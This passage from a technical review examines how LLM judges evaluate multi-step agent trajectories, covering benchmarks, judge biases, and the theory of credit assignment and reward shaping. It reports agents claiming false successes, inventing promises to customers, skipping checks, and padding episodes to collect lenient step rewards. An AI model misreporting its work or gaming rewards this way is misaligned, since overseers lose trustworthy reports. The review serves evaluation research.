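Newer judges can read far longer records in one go. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate group at Nvidia, tested this in *OSWorld-Pro* on agents that operate a desktop computer. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a bar chart to a spreadsheet, each of which depends on earlier ones. Human annotators then marked which subgoal each step of the agents' runs was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The runs averaged 55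 steps, and the longest had 149.

The judge had to produce the same labels for a whole run in a single request, with a screenshot for every step. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could accept requests this large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors instead of verdicts on very long runs because there were too many images, the files were too large or the text exceeded the model's limit.

| Agreement with the human labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
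|---|---|---|
| Whether each subgoal was completed | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Whether the subgoal was possible (macro-F1) | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress (macro-F1) | 74.7 | 94.1 |

Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives rare and common labels equal weight. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as good as a person at deciding which subgoals the agent had completed, even though the average input was about 145,000 tokens. This suggests that judges can read long episodes. It was much weaker on the other two questions. The human annotators marked 15.3% of the labels as "not possible", but the judge marked only 5.1%. Without any reasoning it had marked 9.7%, so more reasoning widened the gap. These results are averages over runs of 5 to 149 steps, so accuracy could still fall on the longer runs.

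A subgoal counts as complete if the judge marks it complete at any step, so each extra step adds another chance of a false pass. Under a rule that all steps must pass, each extra step would instead add another chance of a false fail. Suppose a judge wrongly marks an unfinished subgoal complete at 0.5% of steps, independently each time. When acting as the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol spent about 8 steps on a possible subgoal before failing at it, while the open model MiniMax M3 spent about 64. The chance of a false pass would be 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 27% for MiniMax M3. The judge would therefore favour the agent that takes more steps before failing, even if it had no bias toward long episodes.

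Finding errors that nobody has listed in advance is much harder than checking subgoals. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 records of agents answering research questions and repairing software. A judge had to locate each error and assign it to the right category. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both right for only 11% of errors overall, 18% on the research questions and 5% on the repairs. Locating errors was easier than categorizing them, and Gemini located 55% of those on the research questions, so the 11% understates its usefulness to someone who only needs to know where to look.

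The records in TRAIL averaged about 287,000 tokens for the research questions and 617,000 for the repairs, and the longest ran to 7.5 million. Three of the eight models could not read the repair records at all. Models located a smaller share of the errors as records got longer, with a correlation of −0.38. In a straight-line fit, length accounts for about 14% of the variation, but even that may reflect the type of task, because the repairs were a different kind of work as well as longer.

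The gap between the two benchmarks suggests that the effect of length depends on what the judge has to find. It doesn't measure progress from 2025 to 2026, because the tasks are so different. Overlooking details in a long record could make the same judge harsh in one system and lenient in another. It causes false fails if the judge approves an episode only when it finds proof of success, and false passes if the judge approves unless it finds a fault. The judges in AgentRewardBench had to establish that the agent had reached its goal, often without the web pages that could prove it, while those in TRAIL had to search for faults.

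Plan-RewardBench reports an example of leniency in long conversations that ended with an unsafe request. Judges often failed to penalise an agent for complying if it had behaved well up to that point. A judge might similarly overlook a refund agent skipping one check at the end of a trajectory after thirty correct steps.

### Adding steps that do nothing

These results don't rule out a preference for longer episodes. In Plan-RewardBench, Wang, Hu and colleagues describe an "effort bias" in tasks where no tool was useful. Judges often preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that just answered the question. This resembles verbosity bias, with actions in place of words. However, they observed it while analyzing errors and give no rate for it.

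KC proposes a direct test, "step_pad", in *BabelJudge*, the study that measured position and verbosity bias by damaging good answers. The test adds redundant, repeated steps to the end of a copy of a correct trajectory, and the judge compares the copy with the original in both orders. The judge's "trajectory-length bias" is the share of comparisons in which it prefers the longer version. A perfect judge would score 0%, and one that can't tell the difference would score 50%. KC reports results only for single responses, so the test provides no evidence yet about trajectories.

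Anyone who runs the test would have to repeat only harmless steps, such as looking up an order. Issuing a refund twice would cost the shop money, so a judge that rejected the second refund would be correctly penalizing a real fault, and its verdict would not show whether it favors long trajectories.

The test also needs a counterpart in which the shorter trajectory is worse. KC's set includes two candidates, one that removes a step from the middle and one that cuts the trajectory off halfway. A judge that always prefers the longer version would score perfectly on both without noticing what was missing, then fail every padding test. Averaging the results would make the judge look mediocre and hide its simple, very strong bias toward length.

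### Separating length from difficulty

Researchers could test whether length itself causes errors by showing judges the same episode at several lengths. Ameur and colleagues have preregistered a paired test of this kind, which varies how a trajectory is presented, but they have not yet run it.

Researchers could test the effect of length by starting with short episodes that experts have labelled as successes or failures. They would make longer copies by adding harmless steps, such as rereading the refund policy, and have the experts confirm that the labels still apply. The task, the agent's important actions and the result would stay the same, so task difficulty could not explain any change in the judge's verdicts. Researchers could then use the pattern of changes to infer a cause.

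| Explanation | Successes passed | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| The judge prefers longer episodes | More | Fewer |
| The judge misreads longer episodes | Fewer | Fewer |
| The judge takes length as a sign of failure | Fewer | More |
| Only the difficulty of the task matters | No change | No change |

Both columns are necessary because the fall in sensitivity that Ameur and colleagues report fits the second and third rows equally well. It also fits the fourth row if the long tasks were simply harder.

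The copies should vary the number of steps and the number of tokens separately, since the two gave opposite results in Plan-RewardBench. A run can gain 20,000 tokens through twenty extra steps or through one very long tool result. The position of the padding matters too, because a judge may overlook an eligibility check when thirty steps separate it from the refund. Every copy should end the same way, either with a final message or at a step limit. The researchers should also subtract the changes that repetition alone produces, as Lukassen and colleagues did for position bias.

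Using the same episodes with and without padding also reduces the number that experts have to label. Suppose padding changes the judge's verdict from pass to fail on 12% of successful episodes and from fail to pass on 2%. Sensitivity then falls by 10 points, for example from 85% to 75%. With 200 successful episodes, the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. If the researchers instead compared 200 short successes with 200 different long ones, it would be about 4 points, and the short and long episodes would again differ in difficulty.

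Padded episodes are artificial, since a long record full of pointless lookups is not the same as a long struggle with a difficult website. The researchers could therefore also take naturally long successes that a judge rejected, cut out the detours, and check with experts that the shorter record still shows a success. If the judge accepts the shorter record, the length or clutter of the original was at least part of the problem. If the judge still rejects it, the cause probably lies in the task itself or in evidence that the judge never received.

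## What a judge can see of an episode

Judges make some errors on trajectories that have no counterpart in the biases measured on single responses. A fault may leave no trace in the text the judge receives, so even a perfectly fair judge would miss it. In other cases the evidence is in the text, but the judge accepts the agent's description of the work as proof that the agent did it. Reading more carefully can help the judge catch a misleading description, but not a fault that the text doesn't show.

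### Faults planted in a support desk

Mohammadi's simulated support desk, the source of the refund example, makes it possible to distinguish these problems because the location of every fault is known. A fixed script handles each request correctly. Depending on the case, it pays a full refund, pays a refund minus a restocking fee, or escalates the request, for example because the refund window has expired or the order belongs to someone else. A program then makes one edit to a correct run and replays the edited tool calls, so every observation in the faulty run comes from the software. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each type of fault.

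| Fault | What the agent does | Correct refund or escalation? | Reply changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that doesn't exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Refunds the full price without checking eligibility | Only if no fee applied | No |
| Ignored observation | Refunds the full price although a fee applied | No | No |
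| Early stop | Sends a holding message and does nothing more | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Handles the case correctly, then adds a false sentence to the reply | Yes | Yes |

As in the refund example, an outcome judge cannot detect the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, still flagged 34% of the runs with a wrong tool, 34% of those with an invented argument, 74% of those with a skipped check and 76% of those with an ignored observation. Taken alone, these figures wrongly suggest that the judge can detect most skipped eligibility checks, even though it saw none of the steps.

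### Subtracting the clean runs

Mohammadi's remedy is *paired discrimination*, the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean originals that it flags. For n pairs,

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (flag on faulty run − flag on its clean original)

where a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0. A pair adds 1 to the sum if the judge flags only the faulty run, subtracts 1 if it flags only the clean one, and otherwise adds nothing. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing.

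The outcome judge flagged all 50 early stops but also 17 of the 50 clean originals, so its paired discrimination for early stops is (50 − 17)/50 = 0.66. For invented promises, it flagged 25 faulty runs and 17 originals, which gives 0.16. For wrong tools, it flagged 17 faulty runs and 17 originals, which gives zero, and the result is the same for the other three faults that leave the reply unchanged.

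The 74% for skipped checks reflects the judge's tendency to flag most refunds, even correct ones. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds and 10 of 17 correct refunds with a fee, but almost no correct escalations except those for orders already refunded. An agent can skip the check before a refund only when it pays one, so all of these faults occur in refund runs. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged each of the four invisible faults only 20% to 26% of the time, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

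Comparing all faulty runs with all clean runs can overstate how well a judge tells them apart. The outcome judge flagged 61% of faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, a gap of 28 points. Its paired discrimination was 0.16, measured on the 251 faulty runs whose originals were in the test set. The unpaired gap is larger because the faulty runs include more refunds than the clean ones. The earlier comparison of step graders used the gaps between pass rates for sound and faulty steps. Those gaps are also unpaired, so a similar mismatch could distort them.

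### Showing the judge every step

Mohammadi then gave the same model the full trajectory and told it to check each step. The model flagged all 200 faults that leave the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1. With so few clean runs, though, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if one run in twenty were faulty, about 40% of the flags would be wrong.

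This judge saw different information from the outcome judge and had a different task. A further experiment varied the information and the task separately and measured paired discrimination on the same 200 faults.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The judge needs to see the steps, but how much it uses them depends on its instructions. When it saw everything and was told to judge the reply, it flagged every skipped check and wrong refund amount, but only 32 of 50 invented arguments and 6 of 50 wrong tools.

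The step judge still missed most invented promises, flagging 9 of 50. Its paired discrimination was 0.18, hardly better than the outcome judge's 0.16. It caught all eight replies that offered a €10 voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three invented sentences. One reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, though no subscription appears in the record. The judge approved all six steps and passed the run with 92% confidence. Taking a majority vote over three attempts didn't help, because the judge mostly repeated its mistakes.

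These results support only a limited version of the claim that step judging removes outcome bias. A judge that sees the steps can catch faults that don't show in the reply, but seeing the steps didn't make this model better at checking the reply itself. On the two faults that change the reply, adding the steps raised paired discrimination by 0.04, which could be chance.

A weaker model may gain nothing from seeing the steps. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same instructions as the successful step judge, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but had a paired discrimination of about zero. Its explanations still contained information that its verdicts lacked, since it named the correct step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

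Scripted faults are also simpler than real ones. Each faulty scripted run has exactly one fault, whereas a real agent's mistake often leads to others. When the scripted agent refunds too much, its reply still gives the correct amount, and this contradiction makes the fault easier to spot in the full record. Mohammadi also let Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests without a script. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of these episodes, all of them early stops.

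| Judge | Flagged, of 13 faulty episodes | Flagged, of 47 others |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the reply only | 11 | 18 |
| Checks each step | 6 | 4 |

The step judge's large advantage disappeared here. The gap between its two flag rates is 38 points, compared with 46 for the judge that reads only the reply. However, the counts are small, and the checker can't detect wrong tools or invented promises. In the seven faulty episodes that the step judge passed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved.

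### Taking a description for the work

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this kind of ending a "false success", in which the agent says the task is done but the state of the environment shows that it isn't. In τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, nearly half of the failed airline and retail episodes ended this way. Advani asked five judges, none newer than 2025, to distinguish false successes from real ones under several different prompts. The best result was an AUROC of 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Giving the judges the benchmark's own description of the agent's goal didn't raise the best result above 0.65. The judges scored episodes with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

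A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen but, unlike the judges, it had learned from labelled episodes in the same benchmark.

Advani also reports an AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, but this result is weak evidence of whether judges are fooled. All 200 episodes in that test had failed, and they differed only in whether the agent reported success or admitted failure. A perfect judge of completion would therefore have rejected all 200 and scored 0.5.

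Screenshots can mislead a judge just as words can. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 episodes of agents operating phones, each labelled by people as a success or a failure. Six judge designs, each run on five models, misclassified between 9% and 24% of the episodes. The most accurate combination was Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots from across the episode. With only the final screenshot, the same design was 2.4 to 7 points less accurate, depending on the model.

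One study examined the episodes that at least four of five existing judge designs got wrong, separately for two models, to find out why the judges failed.

| Cause | Type of error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on the last screenshot | False fail | 12 | 1 |
| Didn't recognise a valid result | False fail | 9 | 4 |
| The change was not visible | False fail | 7 | 1 |
| No visible confirmation of an action | False fail | 2 | 1 |
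| The screen only looked right | False pass | 8 | 17 |
| The agent did only part of the task | False pass | 5 | 27 |
| The agent broke a condition, such as "nearest" | False pass | 5 | 27 |

GPT-5-mini was mostly too strict on these episodes, and Qwen was nearly always too lenient. Limited evidence can therefore make one judge too strict and another too lenient. Self-preference explains little of the leniency. Qwen was harsher than expected on failed episodes by models from its own family, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference.

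In one false pass, the screen showed a note with the right name and text, but the agent had never saved it. A closer look might have revealed this. In one false fail, the agent added songs to a playing queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot could have confirmed that the songs were there.

Some judges give credit when they can see almost no work. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models as agents and used Qwen3.5-VL-Plus to score 4,096 of the runs, sometimes alongside automatic checks. The judge read a summary of each run, the files the agent had produced and a scoring guide. Automatic rules then picked out 182 positive scores with little sign of work behind them. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed these and found 143 unsupported.

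| What the judge gave credit for | Scores |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated itself until it ran out of context | 86 |
| The correct answer appeared only in the scoring guide | 26 |
| The agent wrote text that looked like a tool call but ran nothing | 20 |
| The output was incomplete or malformed | 7 |
| The agent ran out of time | 4 |

In one run, the agent had to save the cause of an author's death to a file. It printed something resembling a command to write the file, with the correct answer inside, and the judge gave full marks although no file existed. In another, the agent found no anomalies in a table. The judge had all the evidence it needed, but it mistook the scoring guide's answer for the agent's and credited the agent with the two anomalies listed in the guide.

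The 143 cases are 3.5% of the scores, but this is a minimum because Claude reviewed only the runs that the rules had picked out. Open models that the researchers ran themselves, with a short context limit, account for 124 of the cases, including all 86 endless repetitions. These were mostly the weaker agents, so the undeserved credit would have made the gap between weak and strong agents look smaller than it was. In a sample of 100 runs, the audit halved the average difference from human experts' scores, from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1.

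### Several narrower judges

A judge that checks for every kind of fault at once may overlook one that is plainly in the record. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among several judges, all run on Claude 4 Sonnet. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. One judge assesses the plan and another checks whether the agent followed it. Others assess the choice of tools, the individual tool calls, logical consistency and wasted effort.

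Jia and colleagues tested the judges on 59 of the research records from TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues' collection of agent errors marked by experts. They compared the judges with TRAIL's own single judge, to which they added a description of how the agent system works. The breakdown by severity comes from the first version of their paper, where they counted the errors separately.

| | Narrow judges | Single judge |
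|---|---|---|
| All errors found | 267 of 281 (95%) | 154 of 281 (55%) |
| Errors located correctly | 241 of 281 (86%) | 138 of 281 (49%) |
| High-impact errors found | 129 of 129 | 102 of 129 |
| Medium-impact errors found | 92 of 95 | 39 of 95 |
| Low-impact errors found | 46 of 57 | 13 of 57 |

The gain is largest for less serious errors, which fits the idea that a narrow question directs the judge's attention. But part of the gain may come from the one or two worked examples from labelled runs that the narrow judges also received. The paper mentions no such examples for the single judge. The human reviewers who decided whether a judge had found an error may also have been generous. For the tool-call judge, they counted 97% of errors as found, while an automatic grader given the same instructions counted 79%.

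A judge could easily find 95% of the errors by flagging everything, as Llama 3.1 8B nearly did on the refund runs. Jia and colleagues report precision between 37% and 88% for the six judges, but all six published accuracy figures match a count over the 281 known errors alone. In that count, a "false positive" is a real error that belongs to another judge's category, and false alarms on sound steps don't appear.

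The judge that scores wasted effort may be too strict. It found 93% of the errors in its category but agreed with the human score, on a three-level scale, in only 36% of runs. The researchers suspect that it lowers scores for errors unrelated to efficiency.

False alarms accumulate across judges, just as they do across steps when every step must pass. If one flag is enough to fail an episode, six independent judges that each wrongly flag 5% of clean episodes would together fail 26% of them. Running the same judges on clean originals, as Mohammadi did, would show how much of the 95% is real detection.

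### Checking the state of the environment

Another remedy is to inspect the database or files the agent was supposed to change, rather than rely on its report of what it did. On Mohammadi's support desk, checking the final refund or escalation would catch all 125 faulty runs with a wrong outcome and raise no false alarms. But it would pass the other 175 faulty runs, including every run that skipped the eligibility check before a correct refund. Together, this check and the step judge would miss only 41 of the 300 faults, all of them invented promises.

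Checking results during the episode may help too. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the simulated user can also act on the system and see the result, only 3% of failures were false successes. But telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, and Advani warns that a single setting like this can't establish the cause.

The number of violations a state check misses depends on the agent and on which rules count. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, scores runs mainly by the final state of the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined runs that had passed it. GPT-5 judged whether the agent had followed the company's policy, described it accurately, reported data correctly and done what it said it would. It also answered two questions about serving the user. Between 27% and 78% of the successful runs failed at least one of these tests.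 When violations counted as failures, Mistral Large 3's success rate on retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi K2 Thinking's fell from 61% to 27%, which reversed their ranking.

The researchers checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. That makes the flagged violations credible, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and it had the lowest rate of violations, so it could have missed some of its own because of self-preference.

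Not all violations are serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score on τ²-bench. These include doing sums in the reply instead of using the required calculator. In the paper's example, the model added $248 and $259 correctly. A company may care much less about this than about an unauthorised refund.

State checks can also reject good work. Cao and colleagues found tasks where the benchmark penalised a legitimate alternative because it changed the database in an unexpected way. On the AndroidWorld part of their phone data, Wang and colleagues compared the built-in state checker with their simple judge on GPT-5-mini.

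| | State checker | GPT-5-mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| Successful episodes passed | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Passed episodes that were successful | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The state checker's main advantage is that almost everything it passes is a real success. It rejected about twice as many episodes labelled successful as the judge, although the human labellers, who worked from screenshots and the agent's record, may have mislabelled some of them. Someone also has to write a checker for each task, which is why many phone benchmarks use AI judges instead.

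Programs can check the procedure as well as the final state, but they have trouble with agents that don't follow the expected route. Mohammadi's rule-based checker caught every fault of four types on the support desk and missed all the wrong tools and invented promises. An extra rule that required the scripted order of steps caught all 50 wrong tools without flagging a clean run. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 unscripted episodes that the original rules had passed. In 17 of those 27, the agent had escalated without checking eligibility, which the written procedure requires only before money moves.

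## What credit assignment theory says about biased step rewards

Suppose a customer support agent takes fifty steps and the customer gets the right refund. Some steps made the refund possible, many made no difference, and one or two may have nearly prevented it. The *credit assignment* problem is to work out how much each step contributed to the result. It is central to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximize reward. A step judge simplifies the problem by grading each action directly, but the agent then also learns from the judge's errors. We can use theory to work out the most damage those errors can do and which errors do none.

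### Returns, values and advantages

An agent's *policy*, written π, is its way of choosing actions. For each situation, or *state*, s, it gives the probability of taking each action a. Every step earns a reward r(s, a), and the *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards. Often the whole reward comes at the end, for example 1 for a correct refund and 0 for anything else. The average return of a policy is J(π). Three more quantities describe what happens along the way:

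- The *value* V(s) is the average return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy.
- The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy after that.
- The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than the policy's average action in that state.

An agent that has just read the refund policy might check eligibility 80% of the time. If 90% of its episodes succeed when it checks and 40% succeed when it skips the check, the Q-values are 0.9 for checking and 0.4 for skipping, and the value of the state is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The advantage is therefore +0.1 for checking and −0.4 for skipping.

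### How far wrong step rewards can mislead

If the judge's reward for each step is wrong by at most ε and an episode has at most H steps, the episode's return is wrong by at most Hε. The same bound applies to Ĵ(π), the average return of policy π under the judge's rewards.

Now a developer picks the policy π̂ that looks best to the judge, while the truly best policy is π*. The loss from this choice splits into three parts:

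J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets are each at most Hε. The middle bracket is zero or negative because π̂ has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most 2Hε. If the judge instead gives a single outcome reward that is wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε by the same argument.

For a task worth 1, with ε = 0.02 and H = 50 steps, the step bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the value of the whole task. The outcome bound is 0.04. But it is unfair to assume the same ε for both judges, since an outcome judge that passes a failed episode is wrong by 1. The step judge has the better guarantee if its error per step is less than 1/H of the outcome judge's error.

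The step bound is also a worst case, because the loss reaches 2Hε only if the judge overrates every step of the bad policy and underrates every step of the good one. An error common to both policies cancels, as it does with summed step scores.

Constant leniency does not cancel out when comparing policies that take different numbers of steps. Suppose completing a refund task earns 1 and a lenient judge adds 0.02 for every step it approves. If the judge approves every step, an agent that handles the refund properly in six steps earns 1.12, while one that looks up the order 100 times and never completes the task earns 2.00.

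With a limit of 100 steps, the highest-scoring agent looks up the order 94 times and then handles the refund, for a total of 3.00. If only the refund counts, the extra lookups do no harm. They do harm if the customer gives up waiting, the agent runs out of context, or steps cost money. At a true cost of 0.01 per step, the 94 lookups waste 0.94, yet each still looks worthwhile to the agent because the bonus only has to exceed the cost of a step, which may be tiny.

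Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward on one half of each circle and receiving no penalty on the other.

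### Errors that cancel exactly

The circles stop paying if driving away costs as much as driving closer earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, turn this idea into a general rule called potential-based shaping. Give each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to each step's reward

F = Φ(next state) − Φ(state)

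(If later rewards count for less, the first term is multiplied by the discount factor γ. Here γ = 1.) Over an episode of T steps, the additions sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential between the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out of the sum. The starting potential is the same for every policy, so if the final potential is always zero, the additions change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change their ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

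They meant this to guide learners, but the algebra applies equally to a judge's errors. Suppose a judge becomes too optimistic as soon as the agent finds the order. It overrates the lookup by 0.3 and then, when the expected progress fails to appear, underrates the next step by 0.3. The two errors cancel in the return, so the agent can't gain from them however often it repeats the two steps.

The 'potential' must be zero at the end of an episode, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the agent sees 110 for the good ending and 1,000 for the worthless one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when a model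 learns the potential, training does not guarantee a zero at the end, so developers have to impose it. A judge that mistakes a confident closing message for success violates the condition in the same way, but this error counts only once, however long the episode is.

Is constant leniency one of the errors that cancel? If every episode has exactly H steps, it is. With a bonus of b per step, set

Φ = −b × (steps remaining)

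This potential rises by b at each step and reaches zero at the end. Every policy therefore gains the same total, bH, over H steps, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

If the agent decides when to stop, no such potential exists. In a state where the agent could finish in one step or in ten, the potential would have to be −b for the short route and −10b for the long one, but a state has only one potential. Constant leniency then favours the longer route by 9b. Constant strictness favours the shorter route and can make quitting score higher than finishing the task. If the judge subtracts 0.02 per step and completing the task is worth 1, an agent that completes it in 60 steps scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, while one that gives up after two steps scores −0.04. A developer who knew b could remove this bias towards longer or shorter episodes by also adding b to each episode's reward for every unused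 step.

Errors that cancel must add up to zero around any loop that returns to the same state, and the bicycle bonus fails this test. The test normally can't rule out any errors for language agents, because their state includes the whole record so far and so never repeats. Any errors then fit the formula if Φ(s) is defined as the judge's total error up to s. The only remaining condition is at the end, where the errors must add up to the same total in every complete episode.

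Developers can deliberately use a judge's scores as potentials. The judge scores the agent's situation after each step, and the agent receives the change in score on top of a reliable reward for the result. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from a model that reads images and text. Even wrong potentials leave the ranking of policies unchanged if the final potential is zero and each state's score is the same when the agent enters and leaves it. Two separate calls to the judge could return 0.6 and 0.5 for the same state, and the difference would stay in the total reward.

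A bad potential can still slow learning down. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potential added to its Q-values. A wrong potential therefore acts like a wrong initial estimate, which the learner corrects with experience. More experience reinforces the bias from a constant per-step bonus, because every new reward includes the bonus.

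### Advantages and Q-values as step rewards

The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, but a developer who had that would already have solved the task, a circularity that *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) tries to get around with a substitute. The value function of an ordinary policy is much easier to estimate, and it leads to a useful kind of step reward. On average, the advantage of an action is

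A = r + V(next state) − V(state)

The advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based addition in which the potential Φ is the value function V. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) use this relation in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* to show that advantages can serve as step rewards. If the advantages of any reference policy μ are used as rewards, the average return of a policy π changes from J(π) to J(π) − J(μ). Since J(μ) is the same for every π, the best policy does not change.

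The reference policy can even be poor, but then its advantages may not help much. If it fails from every state, all its values are zero and the whole reward falls on the step that completes the task, so the agent learns no more than it would from an outcome reward.

Q-values lack the −V(state) term, so their sum does not telescope. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give a two-step example. The agent first chooses route B or C and earns nothing for the choice. A good second step earns 1 on route B and 2/3 on route C, while a bad one earns 0 on B and 1/2 on C. The reference policy takes route B and would choose the bad second step on either route. The table adds up the rewards for each route followed by the good second step.

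| Route | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent rewarded with Q-values picks route C and loses 1/3, although every Q-value is exactly right. Route C earns credit at the first step for leading to a state where even the reference policy gets 1/2, and then earns that credit again at the second step. Rewarding the agent with advantages avoids this double counting, because the advantage at the second step subtracts the 1/2 that the reference policy would get from that state.

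This matters for PRMs that predict the chance of success from the current point, since their predictions are close to Q-values. An agent rewarded with the prediction itself could collect 0.9 a step just by staying where the predicted chance of success is 90%. Rewarding the change in the prediction avoids this. The earlier results for the decision model JEV are consistent with this reasoning, because asking if an action had helped gave better results than asking if the task would succeed.

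A judge's errors can still do harm when the step rewards are advantages. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove a bound for estimated advantages in which the loss can be as large as 2H times the typical estimation error, multiplied by a further factor for gaps in the data, so the bound again grows with the horizon H.

### Learning from outcomes alone

A developer could avoid errors in step rewards by using only outcome rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie dispute the usual objection that one number for a fifty-step episode contains too little information. They consider offline learning, where the learner has only a fixed set of n episodes.

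Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the known total in each episode, as closely as possible, and then passes these step rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and total returns lie between 0 and 1. When the horizon doubles, keeping the error the same takes eight times as many episodes. That is a large increase, but the growth is polynomial, and many people had expected it to be exponential.

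The factor C measures *coverage*, or how well data from an old policy represent the new policy being evaluated. Each state-action pair has a ratio of how often the new policy reaches it to how often the old policy did, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy reaches a certain eligibility check in 90% of episodes and the old one reached it in 30%, the ratio there is 3. Ratios for whole episodes would be far larger, because a ratio of 3 at each of ten independent choices multiplies to 59,049.

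Coverage of single steps is enough, which is surprising because the fitted rewards could be 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another, and the total would still be right. Suppose the data contain two ways of reaching a state and two ways of finishing from it, in all four combinations. If all four totals are right, both ways of reaching the state must have the same error, and both ways of finishing must have the opposite one. This error is potential-based, so it does no harm. A new policy that combines steps from the data in a new order will still get the right total.

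The argument holds only if different episodes pass through the same states, which is doubtful for language agents. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge that when a model's state is all the text so far, coverage of steps becomes as demanding as coverage of whole episodes. Two support sessions may reach the same order database state, but their transcripts will differ.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a newer, more exact result on how much extra data outcome labels require. Offline learning from outcomes takes on the order of H⁴ episodes to reach a given accuracy, while the known minimum with step rewards is on the order of H³. These figures assume that returns range from 0 to H, so they are not directly comparable with the H^(3/2) bound. The extra factor of H appears even in a simple chain with one state per step,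 two actions and no uncertainty about what the actions lead to, so it must come from compressing H rewards into one number.

For a fifty-step task, the extra factor could mean that outcome labels require fifty times as many episodes. But a step judge has to give fifty verdicts per episode, so H³ episodes require H⁴ verdicts, where H is the number of steps. Outcome labels require no more verdicts than that. Which method is cheaper in practice depends on whether running the agent or running the judge costs more.

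There are exceptions where learning from outcome labels is impractical. Ren and Xie show that when a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, learning from outcomes can take on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the number of steps. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks at random between a right and a wrong action at each of 20 steps. About one episode in a million succeeds, and all the others have the same label, 0. With accurate step labels, a few episodes would reveal the right action at every step.

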